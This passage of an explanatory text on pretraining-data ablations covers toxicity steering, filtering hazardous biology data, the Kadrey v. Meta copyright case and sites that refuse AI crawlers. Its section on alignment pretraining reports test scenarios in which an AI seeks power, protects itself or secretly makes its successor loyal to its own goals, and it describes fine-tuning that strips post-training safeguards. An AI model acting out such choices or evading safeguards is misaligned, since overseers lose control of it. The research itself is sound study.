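where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Steering subtracts some amount $\alpha$ of the toxicity direction $v_i$ from the model's state. This also changes the amount of concept $j$ in the state, by $-\alpha\,v_i\cdot v_j$. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, medicine, then reducing toxicity also disrupts what the model writes about medicine.

A model trained on little toxic text may not represent toxicity along a clear direction of its own, and more examples could separate it from other concepts. Li and colleagues first tested this idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. Adding examples of that group lowered its entanglement towards the average for the other patterns.

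The experiments on language models used probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting toxic text from the output of one attention head (a small component of an attention block). On average, probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in one trained without it. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes. This matters more than the average because steering changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

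This is decent evidence that toxic text helps a model to represent toxicity, but weaker evidence for the claim about entanglement. A probe's accuracy measures how well a direction separates toxic from harmless text, not how much that direction overlaps with other concepts. If steering had fewer side effects in the model trained on 4chan, that model's loss should also have risen less than the clean model's, but under strong steering it rose by 0.61 nats, compared with 0.28 for the clean model.

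It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one both give a loss of nearly 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3), so its advantage at high steering strengths depends on the test. The advantage is clearer for weak steering and for DPO, where the losses hardly differ and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests.

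Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. With 200 attacks, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Removing hazardous biology

Helping someone misuse biology requires particular facts, whereas producing insults takes little specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the relevant documents from the pretraining data would keep a model from learning those facts. They were mainly concerned with models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them as they like, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

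O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter used a list of technical terms taken from about 24,000 biology papers. The strong form removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A weaker form passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which allowed about half of them back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Both forms were same-budget removals.

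O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biological threats without being dangerous themselves. The original questions are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore made two stricter versions. One drops every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

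On the version with separate scoring, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but retained some ability to pick the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology. These results don't rule out a loss of knowledge about harmless biology, since a filter based on technical terms also removes a lot of ordinary science.

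The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the removed subjects as models with existing safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of papers about those subjects. One existing safeguard, circuit breaking, is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

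O'Brien and colleagues point out that ten thousand steps is not many for a determined attacker, since anyone able to run a hundred can probably run more. They think finding suitable text would be harder. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, and the filtered models did well when given a paper abstract containing the answer to each one. The models had lost the facts but could still read about biology and reason from it, so a search tool could make up for much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

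### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, resist being switched off or seize power. Some researchers worry that a language model told that it is an AI will imitate these descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models on different amounts of such text. Their unfiltered model came from the same project as *Deep Ignorance*, and the others were the same size and also trained on about 550 billion tokens.

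For one model they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative descriptions of other intelligent machines, such as the computer HAL 9000. This same-budget removal affected 9.3% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. For two other models they kept everything and added synthetic news reports, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes decision and behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

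The test had 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action is always the one that would help an AI gain power or protect itself. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

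Straight after pretraining, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 45% of the article questions. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On the textbook questions, the documents about good behaviour reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

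So adding 1% of favourable text did more good than removing 9% of the existing text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never encountered such decisions and had no examples of how to handle them. The result may also be partly due to how closely the added documents matched the test. When the researchers instead added fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, misalignment fell much less. The main documents also had little effect on general personality tests.

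Another reason for caution is that Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so their error bars reflect different wordings of the prompt but not seed noise. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting on a real computer system. The added documents reduced general ability somewhat. After further training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining averaged 45% on seven tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, with drops of 11 points on school science and physical common sense.

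It is also unclear whether the method would add much to thorough post-training. OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action in 7.7% of the article questions when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model given documents about good behaviour scored 9.3% after its own, simpler post-training. The two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but ordinary methods can evidently reach a similar score.

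### How later training reverses a verdict

Almost nobody uses a model straight after pretraining. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with DPO. The next table shows their results on the article questions beside Li and colleagues' results on ToxiGen. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Text in pretraining | Before, without the text | Before, with it | After, without it | After, with it |
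|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts (10% of data) | 41 | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| Existing discussion of AI | 31 | 45 | 28 | 34 |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 45 | 51 | 34 | 21 |
| Badly behaved AI, final stage only | 45 | 67 | 34 | 42 |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 45 | 9 | 34 | 9 |

In the first and third rows, later training reverses the direction of the effect. A developer who tested the models straight after pretraining would have removed the 4chan posts and the documents about badly behaved AI, and ended up with a worse finished model in both cases. In the other three rows, later training changes only the size of the effect.

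Whether a reversal occurs depends on two quantities, the initial harm and the extra improvement that later training achieves because the text was there. The 4chan posts initially raised toxicity by 8 points. DPO then lowered it by 22 points in the model that had seen them and by less than 3 in the other, so the extra improvement of over 19 points outweighed the harm. For documents about badly behaved AI spread through pretraining, the harm was 6 points and the extra improvement was again about 19. When the documents came only in the final stage, post-training still achieved an extra improvement of about 14 points, but the initial harm was 22. (A model that starts out worse also has more room to improve, which probably accounts for part of the extra improvement.)

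Timing therefore matters as well as content. The late documents did more initial harm even though there were only a tenth as many, perhaps because the model had less time to learn anything else afterwards. This can't be the full explanation, because the model that had seen documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining became less misaligned early in the final stage, while it was still receiving more of them. Tice and colleagues found no clear explanation. They trained only one model per condition, so repeating the experiment with other seeds would be especially useful for this row of the table.

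The effect of the 4chan posts also depends on the kind of further training. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the 4chan model was less than 2 points ahead of the clean one, so the posts would have made little difference.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing tendencies such as rudeness. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily acquire it. A tendency needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text, and a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. They point to models that Maini and colleagues trained on data filtered for harmful content, which did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

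The rule fits the biology and 4chan results. It fits the results on AI text less well, because removing existing discussion of AI reduced a tendency, and part of that reduction remained after post-training. Toxicity recognition is another awkward case, because the developer wants to keep this ability, and Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakened it even after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

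A developer should give both models in an ablation the same further training before comparing them, at least when measuring tendencies. This adds little to the total computation. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1% of the 550 billion tokens in pretraining.

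## Books in Llama's training data and the case of Kadrey v. Meta

In July 2023, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books without permission. The case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, made some of Meta's own ablations public. Meta's staff measured gains of around 5% on some tests from training on a library of pirated books, while an expert witness for Meta put the effect of a single book below 0.06% and called it noise. These figures can both be correct because the first is for a whole library and the second is for one book.

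### Meta's tests of pirated books

LibGen (Library Genesis) is a shadow library, a website that offers books for free download whether or not they are under copyright. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) states that Meta first downloaded it in October 2022 to find out whether training on books was worthwhile, and planned to buy licences if it was. The authors' lawyers add in the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that the download contained more than two million works of fiction, and that an internal document proposed measuring performance with different amounts of LibGen data to decide which licences to buy.

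In April 2025, Barr and Dixit described some of Meta's ablations in a *Business Insider* article, which the blog News Controller (2025) reposted. Training on science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's performance by 4.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Training on fiction alone improved it by 6%. On SIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations, the gains were as high as 5.5%.

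The article describes the books as an addition to the training data. But according to the news site dev.ua, which summarised the same article, Meta replaced some of the existing data with LibGen books and retrained the model. The gain then depends on the text that Meta removed as well as on the books, and dev.ua doesn't identify that text. If it was poorly filtered web pages, removing them may have produced part of the gain. In the ablations by Longpre and colleagues and by the Falcon team, books helped when the alternative was the rest of the Pile, but not when it was clean web text.

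The percentages are also ambiguous, because they could be relative improvements or percentage points. A rise from 60 to 63.6 is a 6% relative improvement but only 3.6 points. BoolQ is a poor choice for a small ablation because small models' results on it don't reliably predict a large model's. Fiction alone beat the wider mix of books by only 1.5%, which could be noise from the random seed unless Meta repeated the runs.

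Another internal document makes the gains look less certain. The authors' lawyers quote a summary of Meta's tests of LibGen fiction, which reported that results from December showed a "negligible" upside and significant legal limitations. This is hard to reconcile with a 6% gain from fiction. The summary may have averaged many tests and the reported gains may have been among the largest, or the two documents may describe different models. It seems reasonably likely that the books helped on some tests, but the average benefit could be much smaller than 5%.

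Meta nevertheless decided in spring 2023 to train on LibGen, after it failed to obtain licences and the question reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Its engineers compared LibGen with publishers' catalogues, and in one case dropped a possible purchase because LibGen already contained 90% of the titles. In 2024, after downloading Anna's Archive, an even larger collection, Meta planned to approach only the publishers with the most books missing from it.

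This policy values each licence by what it would add to the data Meta already had. A pirated copy and a licensed copy of the same novel are perfect substitutes, so once Meta had the pirated copy, buying the licensed one would have added nothing to the model, however much the novel itself contributed.

### A single book and the seed noise

In an April 2025 blog post, Vincent discusses the expert's claim, as reported by *Vanity Fair*, that a single book influences results on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". The post also relays AI researcher Lucas Beyer's criticism that such a number means little without the size of the model, the length of training, the exact benchmarks and the variation between runs.

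As an illustration, suppose that benchmark scores have a standard deviation of half a point between runs, and that 0.06% means 0.06 points. By the sample-size rule for seed noise, detecting the effect would take $16\times 0.5^2/0.06^2 \approx 1{,}100$ runs with the book and as many without it. Nobody pretrains a large model a thousand times, so the expert was right that a change of this size can't be told apart from noise. But for the same reason, a test with a few runs can't show that the book contributed nothing.

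A contribution of 0.06 points from one book would be enormous. If the effects of books added up, 84 books would supply a gain of 5 points, and two million would supply 120,000 points, although the maximum score is 100. Two million books could produce a 5-point gain by contributing only 0.0000025 points each, which is 24,000 times smaller than the expert's limit. A book could therefore contribute its full share of a substantial benefit and still fit the expert's description of worthless.

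Books are also partial substitutes for one another, so removing one has even less effect than its equal share of the total. A model that has read 1,999,999 books has little left to learn about dialogue from the last. To see how much this matters, suppose that $n$ interchangeable books raise a score by

$$5\left(1-e^{-n/500{,}000}\right)$$

points. The first books then teach the most, and the gain levels off at 5. The table shows what a developer with two million such books would lose by removing some of them, and how many runs per condition it would take to detect the loss with the same seed noise as before. All the figures are invented.

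| Books removed | Loss in points | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000018 | 120 trillion |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 1.2 million |
| 200,000 | 0.045 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 12 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.9 | 1 |

Adding up two million single removals gives a total of 0.37 points, about 7% of what the developer would lose by removing all the books at once. In this example the expert's limit of 0.06 points corresponds to removing about 250,000 books. (The Shapley value would credit each book with an equal share of the 4.9 points, because the books are interchangeable.)

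Real books differ from one another, and a curve fitted to real data might level off after fewer or more books than this one. But with any curve that levels off, the books seem to contribute almost nothing when measured one at a time, even though a developer who removed them all would notice the difference in a single training run.

### What a model remembers of one book

One book can have a measurable effect on a test about that book. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, used such a test to study Books3, a collection of pirated books in the training data for the first two generations of Llama. They asked commercial and open models to fill in a character's name blanked out of a short passage. The models guessed more names correctly for books in Books3 than for books outside it.

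This comparison requires no retraining, so outsiders can apply it to models whose training data they can't change. But the two sets of books may differ in other ways. A famous novel is more likely to be in a pirated collection, and also more likely to have its characters discussed all over the web. Jia and Nagaraj tried to deal with this by using Books3's uneven coverage of publication years. They found a larger effect for less popular books, as one would expect if web pages about popular books substitute for the books themselves.

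Matthew Sag, a law professor who studies copyright and AI, objects that name-guessing measures recall of particular books, not a model's general performance. The objection is sound, and the design makes the problem worse than it might appear. Suppose that training on Books3 raises accuracy by $a$ on the books it contains, and also makes the model better at reading novels in general, which raises accuracy by $b$ on every book. The difference between the two sets is

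$$(a+b)-b=a,$$

so the general benefit cancels out, however large it is. The study is good evidence that access to a book's text affects what a model knows about that book, but it can't put a value on the book as training data.

Recall also varies widely between books. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from books and calculated the probability that they would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. A better than even chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token.

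Figures for individual books can differ by a factor of more than 300, which a single figure for "a book" would not show. The 42% figure does not measure the effect of removing the novel from LibGen, because the web contains other copies and many quotations. A model trained without the LibGen copy might still memorize much of the novel.

### Each side's use of the numbers

The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The market effect usually matters most, and the dispute over the value of books arose mainly under that factor. The authors argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, and Meta replied that nobody would have paid such fees.

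In Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), its lawyers cite a declaration by their expert, Ungar, to argue that a language model needs so much text that any individual book contributes a negligible amount. Because authors usually keep the right to license their books for training, the lawyers argue, Meta would have to conduct hundreds of thousands of negotiations, perhaps millions, over books that each have almost no value. If each negotiation costs more than the book is worth to the buyer, then on their account no market can form and the authors have lost no income.

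This argument has merit, because a buyer who already has two million interchangeable books has no reason to pay more for another than it adds, which is close to nothing. It also fits the claims before the court. The authors had sued on behalf of everyone whose copyrighted work Meta had used to train Llama, but Meta proposed deciding the claims of the thirteen named authors first, and the court agreed. Their books were a tiny part of what Meta had copied, so removing all of them would probably have had no detectable effect either.

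The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on what Meta had been willing to do to get books. One employee called books the best resource they could think of, and another said it was "really important" to get them quickly. The head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. In June 2024, a strategy document for Llama 4 set a target of licensing roughly 10–20% of its text and noted that competitors were already making such deals. A company doesn't normally plan to spend $100 million on data whose effect on its models is only noise. If publishers can sell rights to whole catalogues, Meta could also avoid most of the cost of negotiating over each book.

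Each side also needed the opposite argument elsewhere. The authors' lawyers tried to show that piracy was unnecessary by pointing out that Meta had trained models without LibGen, and argued that the pirated books had made its models only marginally better. Meta justified copying books in full by arguing that Llama's usefulness depended on it. Neither side's position was strictly inconsistent, because a collection can be valuable even if each book in it is dispensable, or if the whole collection is. But a judge who accepted a single number for "the value of books" would have had to reject part of each side's case.

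Vincent argues that technical methods alone cannot determine how to group the data in such a dispute. The 0.06% figure is relevant if every author bargains alone. At the other extreme, all the creators of training data could bargain as a single group and claim credit for the model's entire performance. He thinks both extremes are unrealistic and recommends measuring the contributions of whole sectors, firms and interest groups, depending on who can bargain together.

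That seems right as a guide to what authors could charge. On the invented curve, though, bargaining power grows much faster than the size of the group. An alliance with half of the two million books could threaten a loss of only 0.59 points out of 4.9, since the developer would still have the other half. A few large groups outside the alliance could undercut it, so the authors would need nearly everyone to join.

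### The ruling of 25 June 2025

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on the claim that training Llama on the books infringed copyright, but Judge Vince Chhabria accepted much of what the authors had said about the books' value. He called books "especially valuable training data" because they are generally well written and keep a consistent style and structure over many pages, which helps a model work with long texts. Common Crawl supplied about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2, but by his account Meta particularly needed books.

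He then rejected lost licence fees as a harm under the fourth factor. Anyone who uses a work without permission avoids paying for that use. If the unpaid fee counted as market harm, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case, and the reasoning would be circular. Whether a market for training licences exists, or could exist, was therefore irrelevant, and the two sides' long argument about the price of a single book did not affect the result.

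Chhabria addressed the low value of a single book later in the order, when he responded to Meta's warning that an adverse ruling would harm the public interest. He wrote that even if one book is worth too little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license large numbers at once. He expected publishers to acquire the necessary rights from authors. So he saw the low value of one book as a reason to trade in larger groups rather than as a sign that books have no price.

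The authors also argued that Llama could reproduce their text. Neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 tokens in a row from any of their books, which fits the low figure for *Sandman Slim*. The argument might go differently for the owner of a heavily memorised book. Chhabria compared Llama with Google Books, a search tool that another court had found to be fair use even though it let users see up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets. The 42% for Harry Potter is not directly comparable with that 16%, because someone has to supply the preceding text to get each passage, but this does not clearly make it harmless.

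He was more interested in a third kind of harm, which he called market dilution. Models can produce huge numbers of books, which could take sales from human authors even if they copy nobody's sentences. He expected plaintiffs to win many future cases with this argument. He wrote that courts should measure the harm by comparing the present world with one in which developers did not train language models on copyrighted books, rather than with one without language models.

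This is a leave-group-out counterfactual. The group is all copyrighted books, and the measured quantity $f$ is the harm that a model's output does to the market for the authors' work. Chhabria presumed that a model trained only on public-domain books would be significantly worse, all else being equal, and cited evidence that training on books improves creativity and long-form writing. But the authors had presented nothing about how the threat to their sales would differ if the model were trained without copyrighted books.

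Meta's reported ablations would not have supplied the missing evidence. They measured answers to short questions, and a model can improve at those without getting better at writing a romance novel. A more useful experiment would train one model with copyrighted books and another with public-domain books or other text in their place, then have readers compare novels written by the two. Some developers have trained models without copyrighted books, but those models usually differ in other ways too. Even if readers found a large difference in quality, the experiment would not show how many people would buy the machine-written novels, or whether they would buy them instead of the plaintiffs' books in particular.

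Meta presented evidence from an expert who found no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books shortly after the release of Llama 3. That is a weak test of long-term harm, but the authors offered no data to counter it. Chhabria found that Meta's use of the books was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. He ruled for Meta because they had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution.

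The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summary accurately lists the outcome as "Fair use found", but this could mislead a quick reader. Judge Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general. It applies only to thirteen authors who, in his view, made the wrong arguments. In a separate decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, he dismissed their Digital Millennium Copyright Act claim because it could not succeed if the copying was fair use.

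Other judges may reject the idea of market dilution. Two days before the ruling, Judge Alsup of the same court rejected it in a case against Anthropic, comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria thought this was a poor analogy because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time.

### The case since the ruling

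The remaining part of the original case concerns how Meta obtained the books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer can upload parts of a file to other users while still downloading the rest. The authors say that Meta illegally distributed their books in this way. According to their brief, Meta's expert calculated that other users could have received about 40 terabytes from Meta in 2024, or 30% of what Meta had downloaded. Meta says there is no evidence that it distributed any of the thirteen authors' works.

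In March 2026 Chhabria "reluctantly" allowed the authors to add a further claim, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The legal news service MLex says the case now covers both direct distribution and helping other BitTorrent users to infringe. These claims depend on what Meta uploaded, so how much the books contributed to Llama matters much less to them. *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports a schedule that set a hearing on the added claims for 25 February 2027.

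The thirteen authors have also asked Chhabria for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, they argue that the fair-use question is new and that courts have already answered it differently. An appeal could reopen whether lost licence fees count as harm, and so the dispute over what one book is worth.

Other plaintiffs have brought cases before the same judge, Chhabria. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media will go to trial on 3 May 2027, three weeks earlier than planned. On 28 October 2026, Chhabria found three more author suits, by Hobbs, Older and Sheard, to be related to Kadrey's and ordered their reassignment, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits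 against Meta* (2026). The 2025 ruling doesn't bind any of these plaintiffs, so if they challenge the training itself, they can present the evidence of market dilution that the first thirteen authors lacked.

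## Leaving out websites that refuse AI crawlers

Kadrey and other authors sued Meta after it had trained on their books. A website owner can object in advance with robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of the site crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit. The file can allow or disallow individual crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, for the whole site or for certain folders. Crawlers obey it voluntarily. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the format can't distinguish training from search indexing or state a price, so a publisher willing to sell its text to AI companies can't say so in the file.

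If enough websites refuse AI crawlers, models trained on the rest may get worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training models with and without the refusing sites. They call the difference in test performance the data compliance gap. This is a leave-group-out effect in which the group is every site that refuses AI crawlers.

### New refusals and old pages

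Common Crawl checks robots.txt on the day its crawler visits, so a newspaper that began refusing crawlers in 2023 still has years of articles in the archive. Fan and colleagues took FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational English pages from Common Crawl, and looked up each site's robots.txt as of January 2025. If a site blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers, they removed all its pages, regardless of when they were crawled.

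This cut the number of tokens by 8%. News, science and health sites lost the most pages. The overall mix of topics hardly changed, although the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell a little and the share of personal blogs rose.

The unfiltered dataset was already incomplete. A site that blocks CCBot disappears from later crawls, so its recent pages are in neither version. The experiment therefore measures only what a developer loses by applying refusals to old pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

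Fan and colleagues then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using 100 billion tokens each time. This was a same-budget removal, and the filtered dataset still held about 4.5 trillion tokens, so the missing pages were easy to replace with some 8 billion tokens of fresh text from other sites. A developer who planned to train on the whole dataset would instead have to repeat text or stop earlier.

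The third model was trained as if all news publishers had opted out. Removing the sites of 1,158 listed publishers from the filtered dataset cut another 4% of the tokens.

### Three nearly equal averages

The table compares the three models on ten general tests and on questions that Fan and colleagues generated from *New York Times* articles. The nine-test averages leave out WinoGrande, in which a model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

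| Test | Guessing | All sites | Without refusing sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | – | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of the other nine | – | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| *New York Times* questions | 25 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

Neither removal hurt the average score on the ten tests. (The third model's average of 42.6 seems to be a slip, since its ten published scores average 42.75, the same as the second model's.) Fan and colleagues conclude that a model loses almost no general knowledge when its developers honour refusals.

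That may well be true, but the experiment is too small to establish it precisely. Each model appears to have been trained only once. The WinoGrande score rose by 5.3 points when the refusing sites were left out, and there is no obvious reason why removing them would improve this ability, so most of the change is probably noise. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on all sites is ahead by 0.3 points instead of behind by 0.3. The Falcon team, averaging six similar tests, treated differences below about 1.4 points as possible noise. By that standard, a real loss of one point could easily have gone unnoticed here, though a loss of several points would probably have shown up.

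Some of the tests could hardly have shown a drop in score, because the model trained on all sites already did little better than guessing. It scored 20.8 on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20, and 27.4 on OpenBookQA, where guessing gets 25.

The model trained without refusing sites did do worse on two of the six categories in Pinocchio, a set of factual questions: facts from tables and lists, and false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical pages contain many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist falsehoods. Differences in two categories out of six, with one run each, could be due to chance. But the second explanation is consistent with data on which sites refuse. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), quoted in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), reports that among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0%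 of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who honours refusals therefore removes reliable reporting at a much higher rate than false reporting.

### Copies on other websites

Some of what a publisher has published remains in the training data after its website is removed. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the dataset for documents that shared 50 consecutive words with pages from three sites that refuse AI crawlers.

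| Refusing site | Matching documents, all sites | Matching documents, without refusing sites | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

For the *New York Times*, many of the remaining matches were articles that other websites had copied or quoted, such as a report on a quantum computing laboratory that reappeared on a personal website. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and agency reports, so a match often means that both sites took the text from a third source. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly passages that Stack Exchange and the other site had both quoted, including some lines of Edgar Allan Poe. The counts thus include text that never belonged to the refusing site. They also miss paraphrased articles, which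 would teach a model the same facts.

Fan and colleagues suggest that copying explains why the third model did no worse on questions about recent changes and political claims, where one would expect newspapers to matter. The copies are substitutes, in the sense used earlier. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) supports the general idea with a more controlled experiment. The experimenters removed the subjects of certain facts from Persian training text. As a check, they also removed a similar amount of text at random, which left the model's recall almost unchanged because the evidence for the facts was still there.

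Other people's writing also depends on the newspapers. An encyclopedia article about an election stays in the dataset after the newspapers its editors consulted are removed. The third model therefore shows what a developer loses by deleting the newspapers' pages, but it can't show what a model would know if the newspapers had never reported the news.

The *New York Times* questions come closer to measuring what the newspaper itself contributed. Fan and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the newspaper's articles. Without the refusing sites, the score fell from 28.9% to 27.5%, while the ten-test average didn't fall. Guessing gets 25%, so the drop is about a third of the model's margin above guessing. But it amounts to only 14 questions, so chance could explain it. When prompted with the opening of an article, the filtered model reproduced slightly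 less of the original wording, as one would expect after removing the newspaper's own pages.

More training on other websites made up for the loss. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without the refusing sites scored 30.2 on the same questions, higher than the model trained on 100 billion tokens from all sites. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without access to the articles, though it had also generated the questions. The small models have only 1.5 billion parameters and answered so few questions correctly that they are poorly suited to detecting what one newspaper contributes.

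### Putting medical sites back

Fan and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took a model trained only on permitted sites and added back one group of refusing sites during the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. This takes much less computation than a full run, because several cooldowns can start from the same model. The groups were ten news sites, nine medical sites and six mathematics and science sites, all from the 50 sites that had lost the most pages.

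The table shows two relevant tests. PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research papers, and one category of Pinocchio covers public health and science. The column headings give the total length of training, including a cooldown of 10 billion or 100 billion tokens.

| Sites in the cooldown | PubMedQA, 100 billion | Pinocchio, 100 billion | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Pinocchio, 1.7 trillion |
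|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted sites only | 57.4 | 41.5 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| With news | 57.2 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| With medicine | 57.0 | 42.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| With mathematics and science | 56.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Restoring the medical sites raised the PubMedQA score from 61.4 to 63.0 after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, but brought no gain after 100 billion. Fan and colleagues treat the medical result as the one clear gap in this experiment, which is plausible because both tests improved in the longer run. However, PubMedQA's standard test set has 500 questions, so a rise of 1.6 points is eight more correct answers. Fan and colleagues also describe the gap on Pinocchio as a whole as less prominent after the longer training, the opposite of the pattern on PubMedQA.

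The amount of restored text may explain why the medical sites helped only in the long cooldown. Fan and colleagues added each group at its natural share of the dataset. The medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the total, so the long cooldown would have included around 220 million tokens of medical text and the short one 22 million. The news sites hold about 1 billion tokens, which works out at 22 million tokens in the long cooldown and 2 million in the short one. It is unsurprising that 2 million tokens made no visible difference to a model already trained on 90 billion. The comparison can't show that medical publishers matter more than newspapers, because it restored ten times as much medical text as news.

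### When many sites leave together

Researchers studied coordinated refusal to share data before it became an issue for language models. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data to pressure a technology company. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such strikes in *Data Strikes* (2019) against recommender systems, which predict what people will like from their earlier choices. *Data Leverage* (2020) proposed judging a strike by how much the missing data matter to the company's system, and suggested recruiting the most active users because their data have the most influence.

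A website that refuses AI crawlers is only partly comparable to a person who withholds film ratings. The person's ratings contain information about their tastes that the company may have no other way to get. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, the AI developer loses the newspaper's wording, but other sites usually describe the same events.

Suppose a fact appears on $m$ websites and each refuses AI crawlers with probability $q$, independently of the others. The fact disappears from the training data only if all of them refuse, which has probability $q^m$.

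| Sites that refuse | Fact on 1 site | Fact on 5 sites | Fact on 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
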